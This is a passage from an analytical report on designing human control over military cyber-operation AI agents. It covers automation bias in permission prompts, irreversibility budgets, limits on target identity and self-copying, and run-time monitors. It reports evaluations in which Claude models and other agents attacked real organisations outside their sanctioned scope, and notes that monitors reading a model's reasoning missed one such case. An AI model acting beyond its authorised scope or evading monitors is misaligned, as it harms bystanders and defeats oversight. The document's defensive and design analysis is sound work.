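Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on this tendency. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

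Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed, so the checker and a human together would still have missed 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the checker missed seem to have been unusually hard for people as well, which weakens the case for relying on human approval as a second line of defence.

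Anthropic sells the checker and does not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and an officer who will be held responsible for cutting off a headquarters may read more carefully than they did.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and some of the rejected plans will be matters of taste. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal when they can see its purpose. A reviewer may do better with one plan to contain an intrusion than with a stream of separate isolation requests.

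Many users stop reviewing actions altogether. Anthropic's usage study of February 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let about 20 per cent of sessions run with every action approved automatically. After some 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 damage reports. In 80 cases the user had switched the prompts off, in 31 the prompt failed to show what the command would do, and some cases involved both. Because these reports cover only cases of harm, they cannot show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a commander should not treat a long run of approvals as proof that an agent should be given more freedom.

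None of these figures comes from military operators, so a unit should measure its own. It can add proposals it knows are wrong to the live queue, block them from running, and count how many its reviewers refuse. It also has to count refusals of good proposals, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every bad one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful design. In it, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four displays. Two of the displays presented the same facts and differed only in layout, which separates the effect of layout from that of information. A specification could set a minimum catch rate and give no credit under MIL-STD-882E for human approval when reviewers fall below it.

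### Staffing, and what approving a class changes

Suppose that, during an intrusion, the defensive agent proposes 600 isolations an hour and each takes 90 seconds to review. That creates 15 hours of review work every hour, so approving each action would require 15 reviewers working without pause. Because proposals arrive unevenly, a team with no spare capacity will fall steadily behind. To keep reviewers busy only 80 per cent of the time, the unit needs 19 (15 ÷ 0.8 = 18.75). Staffing those 19 positions around the clock takes about 80 people on 40-hour weeks.

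If 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong, 12 wrong ones arrive each hour, and reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than two. A unit could manage with two reviewers by cutting each review to ten seconds, but that would solve only the staffing problem.

According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often let users choose only between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they barely control. Approving classes of action avoids both. Suppose 540 of the 600 proposals concern office workstations, and the commander has approved isolating any of these for up to 30 minutes if two independent sensors report the same intrusion. The other 60 concern servers and still need individual review, which takes 1.5 reviewers. Checking a random 5 per cent of the workstation cases adds 27 reviews an hour, which takes another 0.7 of a reviewer. The total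 is 2.2 reviewers, so three people can do the work with time to spare.

The commander now judges a rule in advance instead of judging each machine during the event, so a mistake in the rule will recur. If 2 per cent of the 540 isolations each hour are wrong, there will be about 11 wrong isolations an hour. A 5 per cent sample has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them in the first hour and about an 80 per cent chance over three hours. The reviewer must then recognise the mistake. Meanwhile, the 30-minute expiry limits the harm from each wrong isolation.

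Sound approval rules are easier to write for consequences than for commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups permissions under everyday consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. A military list might include disconnecting a server, altering data and acting outside the home network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two other ways to reduce approval prompts. Some products bundle related actions into one decision, and others let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions that reach outside it.

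Approvals for whole classes of actions tend to widen. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved commands in advance, and Anthropic found that many of these rules covered whole programming-language interpreters, which in practice allows almost any action. A standard should forbid class approvals that allow arbitrary code to run, and require each approval to include an expiry date and the name of the person who gave it.

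### The irreversibility budget

Many small permitted actions can add up to something that nobody would have approved. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget to prevent this, as one part of a larger framework for military AI agents. Each action a has a score ι(a), from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible. The agent keeps a running total of the actions it has taken:

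I_C = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

The commander sets a budget, I_B. When the agent's running total of scores, I_C, reaches that budget, the agent pauses and asks a person for new authority. It must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use. Suppose the offensive agent has a budget of 5, restarting a service scores 0.1, and changing a user account scores 0.5. After 10 restarts and 8 account changes, the total is 1 + 4 = 5, and the agent pauses.

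Several copies of an agent need a joint limit. Sahoo's example has eight drones with budgets of 5 each, 40 in all, and a collective limit of 25. Copies that can't communicate can't keep a joint total, so a commander would have to divide the 25 among them beforehand, at about 3 each. Sahoo's formula counts actions only after the agent has taken them, so an agent that has used 4.9 of its budget of 5 could take an action scored 1 and pause at 5.9. A specification should require the agent to check the total before it acts and refuse any action that would exceed the budget.

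The weak point is that Sahoo has developers assign the scores. Procurement agencies verify the scores, national regulators set minimum standards for the method, and the commander sets only the budget. But the number of actions the agent may take is the budget divided by the score per action (I_B ÷ ι), so the commander controls only one of the two numbers that determine it. If a developer scores an account change at 0.05 when 0.5 would be right, a budget of 5 allows 100 changes instead of 10. Developers have a motive to score low, because a system that seldom pauses does better in a demonstration.

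Actions with a score of 0, such as Sahoo's example of a read-only database query, never count. But on the adversary's network, a query may reveal the agent's presence, which nobody can undo.

Even an impartial developer can't give each command a single score, because a command's effect depends on the circumstances. The same command may isolate a spare laptop or a supply server. Anthropic had this problem with a command that discards a programmer's recent changes, and its checker now looks for unsaved work before making a decision. Adding up scores can also understate the harm of combined actions. An operator can recover if either the original data or the backup is deleted, but not if both are. If each deletion scores 0.2, they total only 0.4, even though the data are gone.

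It would be better for the owner of the affected machines and independent testers to do the scoring, rather than the developer. The owner decides how long a recovery is tolerable, and the testers time the recovery on a replica, including after likely combinations of actions. If four hours is tolerable, an action that takes two hours to undo scores 0.5, and one that takes four or more scores 1. Actions on the adversary's machines score 1 unless the operator can demonstrate a way to undo them.

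The testers can then replay a mission that ended in damage, doubling every score but capping it at 1. If the agent would have paused in time with the doubled scores, the commander's protection depends on scores that may be off by a factor of two or more. Sahoo accepts that the framework's measures still need calibration against real data. Until then, severe and irreversible actions should need individual approval however much of the budget remains. An attacker may also provoke the defensive agent into using up its budget and then strike while it waits for a person, so a pause should leave reversible protections running.

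### Army Cyber Command in 2026

The US Army is already working through these decisions. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people that trains AI agents for cyber jobs. It started with a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October, according to MeriTalk (2026), it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents' missions include securing, defending and attacking networks.

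Each of the US Army's AI agents has the same work role as a human and starts with the narrow permissions of a new operator. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that an agent needs Job Qualification Readiness approval before it joins a supervised mission. Agents practise in a sandbox before they enter the Army's network. Human teams check the agents' work every day and retrain them after errors. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

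Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), said in October that all work still had a human in the loop. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the command plans to loosen the guardrails in steps, and quotes Eubank as saying that no agents "have strayed to this point".

Starting narrow and widening slowly is sensible, but the daily check may be weaker than it sounds. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check would have to cover about three months of human work, so the checkers could examine only a sample. Job qualification also works less well for software than for people, because identical copies of an agent share the same mistakes, while qualified people tend to make different ones.

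A standard could give the governance board a numerical threshold. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions are wrong, the board needs 2,995 independently checked actions without an error. Routine approvals shouldn't count towards that number, because people approve actions so readily. A clean record under tight guardrails also shouldn't count for actions that the agent could not yet take, so each time the guardrails are loosened, the newly allowed actions need their own count.

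Project Griffin goes further towards automatic action. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* quotes the Army's request for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which would respond automatically when hostile or abnormal behaviour meets specified thresholds. This amounts to approving a class of actions rather than each action. The Army received 108 submissions and in October chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* reports that the requirements include an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function. Undoing a wrong firewall setting, however, would not recover the work a unit lost while it was in place.

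Automatic response also makes false alarms more harmful. The Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure isn't enough to set a threshold for automatic action. Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is malicious and the platform wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. Out of a million events, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 92 per cent of automatic responses would hit legitimate activity. The specification should therefore limit both false alarms and missed attacks, and require a test on realistic traffic.

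### The case for machine-speed defence

AFCEA reports that Griffin grew out of an exercise in which the Army asked 14 companies how it should respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that fear of the technology must not stop defenders from using what their attackers use. Army Lieutenant General Jeth Rey says that the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries operate at machine speed. For example, an intruder that takes a new machine every two seconds would take 45 machines during a 90-second review.

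In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against having a person approve every action. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a commander who micromanages. As machines become more capable, they argue, commanders should state their intent and set the level of acceptable risk, as they do with trusted subordinates. But this style of command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and they judge that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts.

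Automating defense for the sake of speed also lets mistakes happen at machine speed. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that small faults in tightly connected infrastructure can spread into system-wide outages, and that AI performs poorly on events unlike its training data. An attacker might also fake signs of intrusion to make the defensive agent disconnect its own side's systems. Sharma and Pursiainen still accept full automation where people are too slow, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, provided that the design assures safety.

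How much of a cyber response needs that speed is still disputed. Isolating a machine often needs it, but once isolation has contained the intruder, wiping the machine or deleting its users' accounts can usually wait, so a standard can let the agent isolate machines under a class approval and require a person's approval for the rest. Isolation is easy to reverse only in moderate numbers. Staff can reconnect 100 workstations in an afternoon, but isolating 5,000 could disable the services they need to reconnect anything. The class approval therefore needs a limit on how many machines the agent may have isolated at one time.

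## Limiting targets, spread and duration

A specification also has to limit where an approved action can take effect, because an agent can act on the wrong machine even when the approval was sound. Bellovin, Landau and Lin (2017), in *Limiting the undesired impact of cyber weapons*, set two conditions for using a cyber weapon discriminately. Its users must be able to aim it at explicitly designated targets, and it must minimise significant harm to everything else. The paper argues that cyber weapons can meet both conditions, but usually need far more intelligence about the target than a bomb does.

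The second condition is harder to meet. According to the National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities*, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, while the reverse is true of physical weapons. Bellovin and colleagues give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server on which the health ministry also relies. An agent that disables this server, exactly as its commander intended, may still cut off the hospitals. Partial damage can be worse than destruction, because other computers often cope with a lost connection but may not detect that the data they receive are late or corrupt. Drafters therefore shouldn't assume that slowing a server down is milder than shutting it off.

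### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Bellovin and colleagues examined attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and the film company Sony, and found that none did significant damage beyond its target. In the Sony case, people picked the machines to attack. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, is more relevant to autonomous agents because it had to recognise its target without human help.

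Stuxnet had to spread by itself to reach the Natanz plant, which had no internet connection. But it also had to stay unnoticed long enough to keep breaking centrifuges, so it could not do damage elsewhere that somebody might investigate. Its designers therefore separated the spreading from the damage. Stuxnet first compared the industrial equipment around it with a detailed description of the equipment at Natanz. If the two did not match, the destructive part stayed locked, although the program could still spread.

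According to *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* (Rovner, 2017), Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers. The only known destruction was at Natanz, but the other infections still created work for the computers' owners. Bellovin and colleagues point out that the standard advice after any intrusion is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, even if the intruder did no damage. At two hours a machine, 100,000 machines would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of one person's working time. The spread may also have hurt the operation. The New York Times reported that Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread too far, though other accounts dispute this.

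NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, had no comparable target checks, and Rovner notes that it did real damage to third parties. The contrast supports requiring a target check, but it doesn't prove that one would have protected NotPetya's victims, since its makers may have wanted widespread damage. A target check is also not enough when the spreading itself is harmful. Bellovin and colleagues conclude that the Morris worm of 1988, which reached about 6,000 machines (a tenth of the internet at the time), would fail their test because of how it spread. The offensive agent therefore needs its separate limit on which machines it may enter, even apart from sovereignty.

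### Dave Aitel's criticism

In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2016) criticised a draft of the article, mainly because its definition of a cyber weapon covers both stealing data and destroying it. States tolerate theft far more than destruction, so he thought policies built on the definition would be incoherent.

Aitel's distinction is right for a list of permitted actions, which should separate reading from altering, but it matters less for limits on spread. *Responsible Cyber Offense*, a later article by Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), observes that spies and attackers often use the same techniques to enter a network and move through it, and that a careless spy can do damage by accident. An agent authorized only to read files therefore still needs limits on where it goes.

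Aitel also rejected the article's warning that an enemy might recover a cyber weapon and reuse it. He asked whether anyone had ever built a second Stuxnet from the original code. A year later, Rovner cited reports that the worldwide NotPetya and WannaCry outbreaks used tools that might have been stolen from the US National Security Agency. If so, Aitel was too confident, although stealing code from its developer is different from recovering it after an attack. A specification should require the agent's code to be protected as carefully in storage as in use.

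The draft that Aitel reviewed limited the second condition to a weapon's "direct effects on the intended targets". The published version dropped that restriction, and a drafter should use the later wording because indirect effects matter so much.

The two sides largely agree on the need for limits. Adams and colleagues want self-spreading software to have clear boundaries and recognise prohibited targets, and they say operators should always be able to stop it. Engineers can also readily build such restraints. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveyed malicious software going back to 1982 and found that it often included ways to select targets, limit its own spread or destroy itself.

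### What authorised limits must state

Events in 2026 suggest that intelligence is no substitute for written limits, although Adams and colleagues also claim that a smarter worm is almost always a safer one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, and their instructions set no limits on where they could look. One fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs a model attacked the real company, and it obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

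In a later assessment, Anthropic found that this model had recognised the company as real but assumed it was a legitimate target because the model could reach the company's systems and the name matched. When researchers replayed parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which agents were deliberately given internet access. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI concluded that evaluators should limit an agent's scope in advance rather than rely on the model to respect boundaries. In both cases the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a military agent would act outside its limits.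 But a military agent would also be instructed to attack something, which was the condition that mattered most.

Authorised limits put the commander's decision into a form that the system can check. For the offensive agent, they might look like this:

| Limit | What the commander states | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target identity | The features that must match, and how fresh the evidence must be | Two supply servers, matched by hardware and function within the past 3.6 hours |
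| Permitted networks | Where the agent may go | The adversary's logistics network, as a list of its segments |
| Protected objects | What the agent must not affect, even inside a permitted network | A clinic's patient records and all safety equipment |
| Intermediate systems | Which machines it may cross, and what it may do there | Office machines in the logistics network, without altering data |
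| Number of copies | The most that may ever exist | Three, including the original |
| Permitted actions | A list of named operations | Read settings; stop the supply service |
| Start and expiry | When authority begins and ends | 06:00 UTC on day 1 to 06:00 UTC on day 4 |

The limits should list what the agent may do, and the agent should refuse anything else. If the drafter lists only what is forbidden, anything left out is permitted, much as happened in Anthropic's exercises when the scope was left unstated. Where two entries conflict, the stricter one should apply.

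Protected objects need their own entry because a clinic's records may be stored on a permitted network. Bellovin and colleagues consider having states publish the addresses of hospitals and similar sites, or mark their computers with an electronic equivalent of the red cross. They note that an army could put the mark on its own command system, that lists of addresses go out of date, and that an agent may reveal itself by looking for the mark. They leave open what a weapon should do when it finds the mark on a machine that intelligence has identified as a target. A standard can require the agent to wait for the commander's decision in that case.

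Planners tend to overlook intermediate systems because they concentrate on the final target. Adams and colleagues report that Russian state hackers have gone through medical devices when they could easily have used something less dangerous. A specification should prohibit programs from even passing through such devices, since that alone can crash them.

Expiry has to cover what the agent leaves behind as well as its actions. In the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers, the hackers left backdoors protected by easily guessed passwords, which Adams and colleagues say exposed tens of thousands of networks to ransomware gangs. By contrast, the Russian operators behind the SolarWinds breach disabled almost all the backdoors they did not need. An offensive agent should close its own backdoors before its authority to act ends. A dormant copy that waits for a signal also needs an expiry,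 or it may activate years later on a machine with a different owner.

### Why an address does not identify a machine

Networks use internet addresses to deliver traffic, but an address gives little information about which machine receives the traffic or who uses that machine. An office may put hundreds of computers behind one public address, and a provider may reassign an address when a customer leaves. Aitel objects that military planners are used to fixed territory, whereas a range of addresses may serve the enemy one day and someone else the next. Servers keep their addresses longer than desktop computers do, but those addresses also change when administrators replace servers or rearrange the network.

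The agent should therefore use an address only to find a candidate, then identify the machine from several independent features. Bellovin and colleagues suggest that the best evidence would be the serial numbers of its components. But in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, the serial number may be only a setting that anyone can copy. It's safer to check both the hardware and how the machine is used, such as which depots send it orders.

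Shared hosting causes a different problem, because the agent may identify the target correctly and still harm other users of the same host. Aitel's blog, which also carries *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), gives the example of a hospital. A planner can draw a boundary around the hospital's own network, but an outside cloud provider may store its patient data and also process military support information and financial trades. An attack on that provider may therefore harm patients without crossing the boundary.

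A specification can handle this by defining the boundary in terms of effects. If the supply server is one of 30 virtual machines on a commercial computer, the agent might stop a program inside it but must not touch the underlying computer or the shared storage and network link. When the agent can't tell whether a machine is shared, it should assume that it is. Bellovin and colleagues suggest that a weapon's controller may also need to watch nearby computers for signs of harm, but such monitoring helps only with connections the planners know about. These rules will rule out some lawful targets, and a commander who wants to attack them will need better intelligence first.

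### How small errors add up

A target check can be very accurate and still cause many mistakes if an agent runs it often enough. If the check wrongly approves 1 machine in 10,000, and copies of the agent run it on 200,000 machines, the expected number of wrong activations is:

200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20

If 40 of those machines are real targets and the agent finds them all, a third of its 60 activations will hit the wrong machine.

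Stuxnet's check was evidently much more reliable, probably because very few computers are attached to equipment like that at Natanz. A supply server looks like thousands of ordinary business servers, so the drafter cannot assume that a check for it will be as reliable.

To reduce the expected number of errors to 0.1, the developers could improve the check until it errs once in 2 million times. Testers would need about 6 million error-free trials to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence. Alternatively, the commander could keep the agent inside a network of 1,000 machines, where the original check would also give 0.1 expected errors (1,000 ÷ 10,000). Limiting the agent's exposure is usually easier to do and to verify than improving the check.

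Identical copies also share the same faults, so their errors can cluster in a way the average does not show. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for critical engineering work, notes that software faults shared by all identical copies are the main cause of simultaneous failures in nuclear control systems. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the check contains a fault that makes it approve every machine built by a certain hospital supplier, and 2,000 such machines are within reach, the expected number of errors is again 20, but the actual number is either none or 2,000.

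The usual defence is to have a second team write another check that works differently. If each check errs once in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same machine once in 100 million. Across 200,000 machines, the expected number of such errors is 0.002. But if both checks rely on the same intelligence file, one wrong entry can make both fail, so the specification should require different evidence as well as different code.

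### Limiting the number of copies

Some designers limit spread by counting generations. The original agent is generation zero, its copies are generation one, their copies are generation two, and so on, until the last permitted generation makes no more. This doesn't fix the total. If each copy makes 1.5 more on average, the expected number after ten generations, including the original, is:

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹⁰ = (1.5¹¹ − 1) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 171

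The total depends heavily on the rate of 1.5 new copies per copy, which the generation limit does not control. At a rate of 1.2, the total is about 32; at 2, it is 2,047. Developers can measure the rate on a test network, but it could be higher on the adversary's network, which may have more machines or weaker defences.

A specification should therefore cap the total directly. As with the irreversibility budget, dividing an allowance among the copies lets them stay within the cap even after they lose contact. The original might start with permission for 12 agents, including itself, and each time an agent makes a copy, it hands the copy part of its remaining permission. However the network is arranged, the agents cannot copy themselves past a total of 12. But the cap controls only the agents' own behaviour, so the owner of an infected machine can still duplicate an agent together with its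 allowance, or restore an old backup in which the allowance is unspent.

The default should be the simplest rule, which is that the agent may not copy itself and an operator must place every copy. This rule would have ruled out a mission like Stuxnet, which had to cross into an isolated plant by itself, so a commander who wants an exception should have to justify it and state the total number of copies.

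### Run-time monitors

Written limits need a mechanism to enforce them, and a complex agent is unreliable at checking its own behaviour. Aviation engineers have a well-developed mechanism called a run-time monitor, a simple component that overrides a complex one before it causes harm. The most useful model for a drafter is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body ASTM publishes and lists as active. It is meant mainly for unmanned aircraft with software that can't be certified by the usual methods, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning.

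The standard calls this software the complex function and surrounds it with four parts that engineers must develop to a required level of assurance:

- **Input manager.** It checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies, and passes on only data that the other parts can trust.
- **Safety monitor.** It watches the complex function, the aircraft or both for signs of danger.
- **Switch.** It determines which component controls the aircraft, and obeys only the safety monitor.
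- **Recovery function.** It takes over when the monitor orders it to, and keeps the aircraft within safe bounds.

ASTM illustrates the design with a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has fitted a version to its F-16s. The complex function in this example is the pilot, who normally has control but may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, the monitor switches control to an autopilot, which pulls the aircraft clear and then returns control to the pilot.

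The basic idea is older than the standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as the Simplex architecture, in which engineers put most of their verification effort into the monitor and the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main controller runs alongside a second one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. ASTM also intends the arrangement to let designers upgrade the complex function with few changes to the original approval, which would suit frequently updated cyber software. It warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function.

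### What transfers to the defensive agent

Engineers can apply most of this design to the defensive agent. The defender runs the management servers, so engineers can route every isolation command through a switch there and have a separate monitor check each one. The monitor needs only a few facts, including how many machines are already isolated, whether the next one is on the protected list, and whether the agent's authority has expired.

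F3269 distinguishes between the bounds that a system must never cross and the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them allows for delay. If the commander permits at most 100 isolated machines at once, the agent isolates 5 a second, and the monitor takes 2 seconds to detect the problem and switch control, the monitor must act at 90 machines:

100 − (5 × 2) = 90

If a supplier sets the threshold at 100, the system will overshoot to 110. ASTM requires designers to account for the delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

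The standard also defines where a monitor offers protection. D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set in which a recovery function works. The system has coverage only where the two overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

If the monitor can detect a wrongful isolation on 9,000 of the network's 10,000 machines and the recovery function can reconnect 8,500, the agent has coverage on 7,500 to 8,500 machines, depending on how the two groups overlap. F3269 forbids using the system outside its coverage, and a cyber standard should do the same. The supplier would then have to list the covered machines, and the agent could act only on those.

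The monitor should judge the agent's actions and ignore its explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of its incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation. A second AI model that reviews the first may catch some errors, but it isn't a simple, verified component in the aviation sense. *GURU* separates the roles by having learned agents propose actions and a rules engine decide when a validated conventional program takes over.

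Some of the aviation design needs changing. An aircraft approaches the ground gradually, so its monitor can wait until danger is close. A file can be deleted without warning and may be impossible to recover, so a cyber monitor must check each irreversible action before it happens. Unlike an aircraft, which has to keep flying, a cyber agent can often make things safe by doing nothing. But if the defensive agent has already cut off a headquarters, its recovery function should also reconnect essential machines, over a channel that the agent cannot block.

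### Monitors on a machine the operator does not own

The offensive agent is much harder to monitor. According to *Certified Control*, engineers can trust a run-time monitor if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. The operator can guarantee neither on the adversary's computer, because the owner can tamper with the monitor as easily as with the agent. The aviation standard F3269 also requires the recovery function to accept only assured data (data backed by enough evidence to trust). The adversary's computer can't provide such data, so a supplier should not claim that an agent running entirely on that computer meets the standard.

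Where a communication channel exists, the operator can keep the complex part and its monitor on a server in its own network, and send out only individual commands that the monitor has approved. The adversary may still deceive the monitor about what a machine is, but can't disable it. This arrangement creates more traffic, which the adversary may notice, and the system loses function whenever the channel fails.

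An agent that must work without a communications channel has to carry its monitor with it. The monitor can still catch the agent's own mistakes, which matters because a faulty agent is dangerous even when nobody has found it. It offers little protection against an adversary who owns the system the agent runs on and has found it there. The commander can compensate with tighter limits, such as fewer permitted actions, no self-copying and an earlier expiry, and by having the agent refuse to act when its evidence is missing or contradictory. The adversary could then stop the agent by feeding it contradictory evidence, but the mission would fail without harming bystanders.

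Tighter limits do not help against an adversary who makes a civilian machine look like the target. An adversary might do this to provoke an attack on a hospital and then publicise it. If the machine has every feature the agent checks for, both the agent and its monitor will approve the action. Before launch, the commander should ask how hard those features would be to fake, and get some of the evidence from sources outside the adversary's network.

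## Designing the controls and displays that operators use

Commanders approve an agent's limits and engineers build its monitors before a mission starts. Once the agent is running, its controller must be able to see and change what it is doing. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines terms that a drafter can use to write those requirements. It covers the functions that make control possible more than the layout of the screen, so a drafter needs another source for display requirements.

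### The terms in TS 8200

Under TS 8200, a controller can control an AI system if the system shows the controller its state and accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. An agent that carries out every command but does not show what it is doing is therefore not controllable in this sense. Even with an excellent display, an agent whose command channel has failed is what ISO/IEC calls "out of control", whether the cause is lost communications, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem.

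A controller need not be a person, so both the officer on duty and the run-time monitor that caps the defensive agent's isolations can be controllers. But an AI system can't be its own controller, because ISO/IEC treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that controls it. A military standard should also state which controls a person must hold, because a product in which one program supervises another could meet the ISO definition with nobody on duty.

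A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can apply control, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serve a particular purpose. Officers also use this phrase for the number of subordinates one person can direct. For the defensive agent, the duty controller's span might include approving a server isolation, reconnecting a machine, protecting a machine from isolation and stopping the agent. Only the commander's span would include raising the cap on isolated machines. The span of a watch officer at headquarters might include only stopping the agent.

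The specification also advises on how to choose a system's states, the stages of operation that a display reports. Each state should mean something to the people using the system, last long enough to test, be observable, and be reachable through defined operations. Suitable states for the defensive agent would be "watching", "isolating", "paused" and "stopped". ISO/IEC warns that a system built on deep learning can always have states that its designers didn't identify, so the display also needs an "unknown" state. The monitor should set it, because an agent in an unidentified state may not report that it is in one.

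### Two meanings of "disengage"

TS 8200 uses "engagement of control" for taking over a set of control points and "disengagement of control" for releasing them. Unlike the Pentagon's "disengage", the ISO term doesn't require the system to halt.

If a contract for the defensive agent requires "a disengage function conforming to TS 8200", the supplier could meet it with a button that logs the controller out. Pressing that button during a malfunction would make things worse, because the agent would continue isolating machines with nobody in charge.

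"Engage" is no safer. Directive 3000.09 uses "engagement" for an attack on a target, so a button marked ENGAGE on the offensive agent's console could mean either "take control" or "attack". A short requirement removes both problems:

> No control shall bear the label "engage" or "disengage". The interface shall use "take control", "release control" and "stop".

Suppliers from the car industry may also use "controllability" differently. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the car-safety standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". Its classes range from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and assume an attentive driver. A cyber standard needs one requirement for whether the system can carry out an operator's commands,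 which TS 8200 addresses, and another for whether a person would react in time, which the car standard addresses.

### The cost of a transfer, and uncertainty during it

A transfer of control is a change of controller. ISO/IEC stresses that it involves only a handover of control points and need not include any command to the system. The outgoing controller releases the points, and the incoming controller takes them and may confirm that it has done so.

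ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources spent plus any effects on the outside world. Transferring control has its own cost, and a transfer ideally stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with little interruption to either side. In cyber operations, the largest costs of a transfer are likely to be the time the incoming controller needs to understand the situation and the decisions delayed meanwhile. A handover that suspends server approvals for five minutes delays one proposal on average if 12 arrive each hour, and five if 60 do. It's better for drafters to limit what a handover suspends than to ban handovers during an intrusion, because a ban would force an exhausted controller to stay on.

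An agent may be halfway through an action when an operator pauses it or takes over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) observes that the designer must decide whether an interrupted agent aborts immediately or finishes its current step, and how to roll back safely after a takeover. Whether to abort or finish depends on the action. An agent deleting a thousand files should abort, but one that has cut three of a server's four connections should usually finish, because a half-isolated server may be useless to its owners and still open to the intruder.

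During a transfer of control, each controller may believe the other is in charge. The ISO/IEC specification classes uncertain states as a type of unsafe state, so a system that cannot identify its controller is unsafe even if it is behaving perfectly. The specification also defines an "atomic operation", which the system either completes in full or does not perform at all. A transfer should be atomic, so that the outgoing controller keeps control if anything fails midway.

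### A drone interface, a command language and an agent architecture

NATO's STANAG 4586 standardises the interfaces between drones, their control stations and military command systems, so that one country's station can operate another's aircraft. It defines five levels of interoperability, based on how much a station can do. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent of each level for a cyber agent.

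| Level | Drone | Defensive cyber agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Receive sensor data through someone else's station | Receive reports forwarded by the owner |
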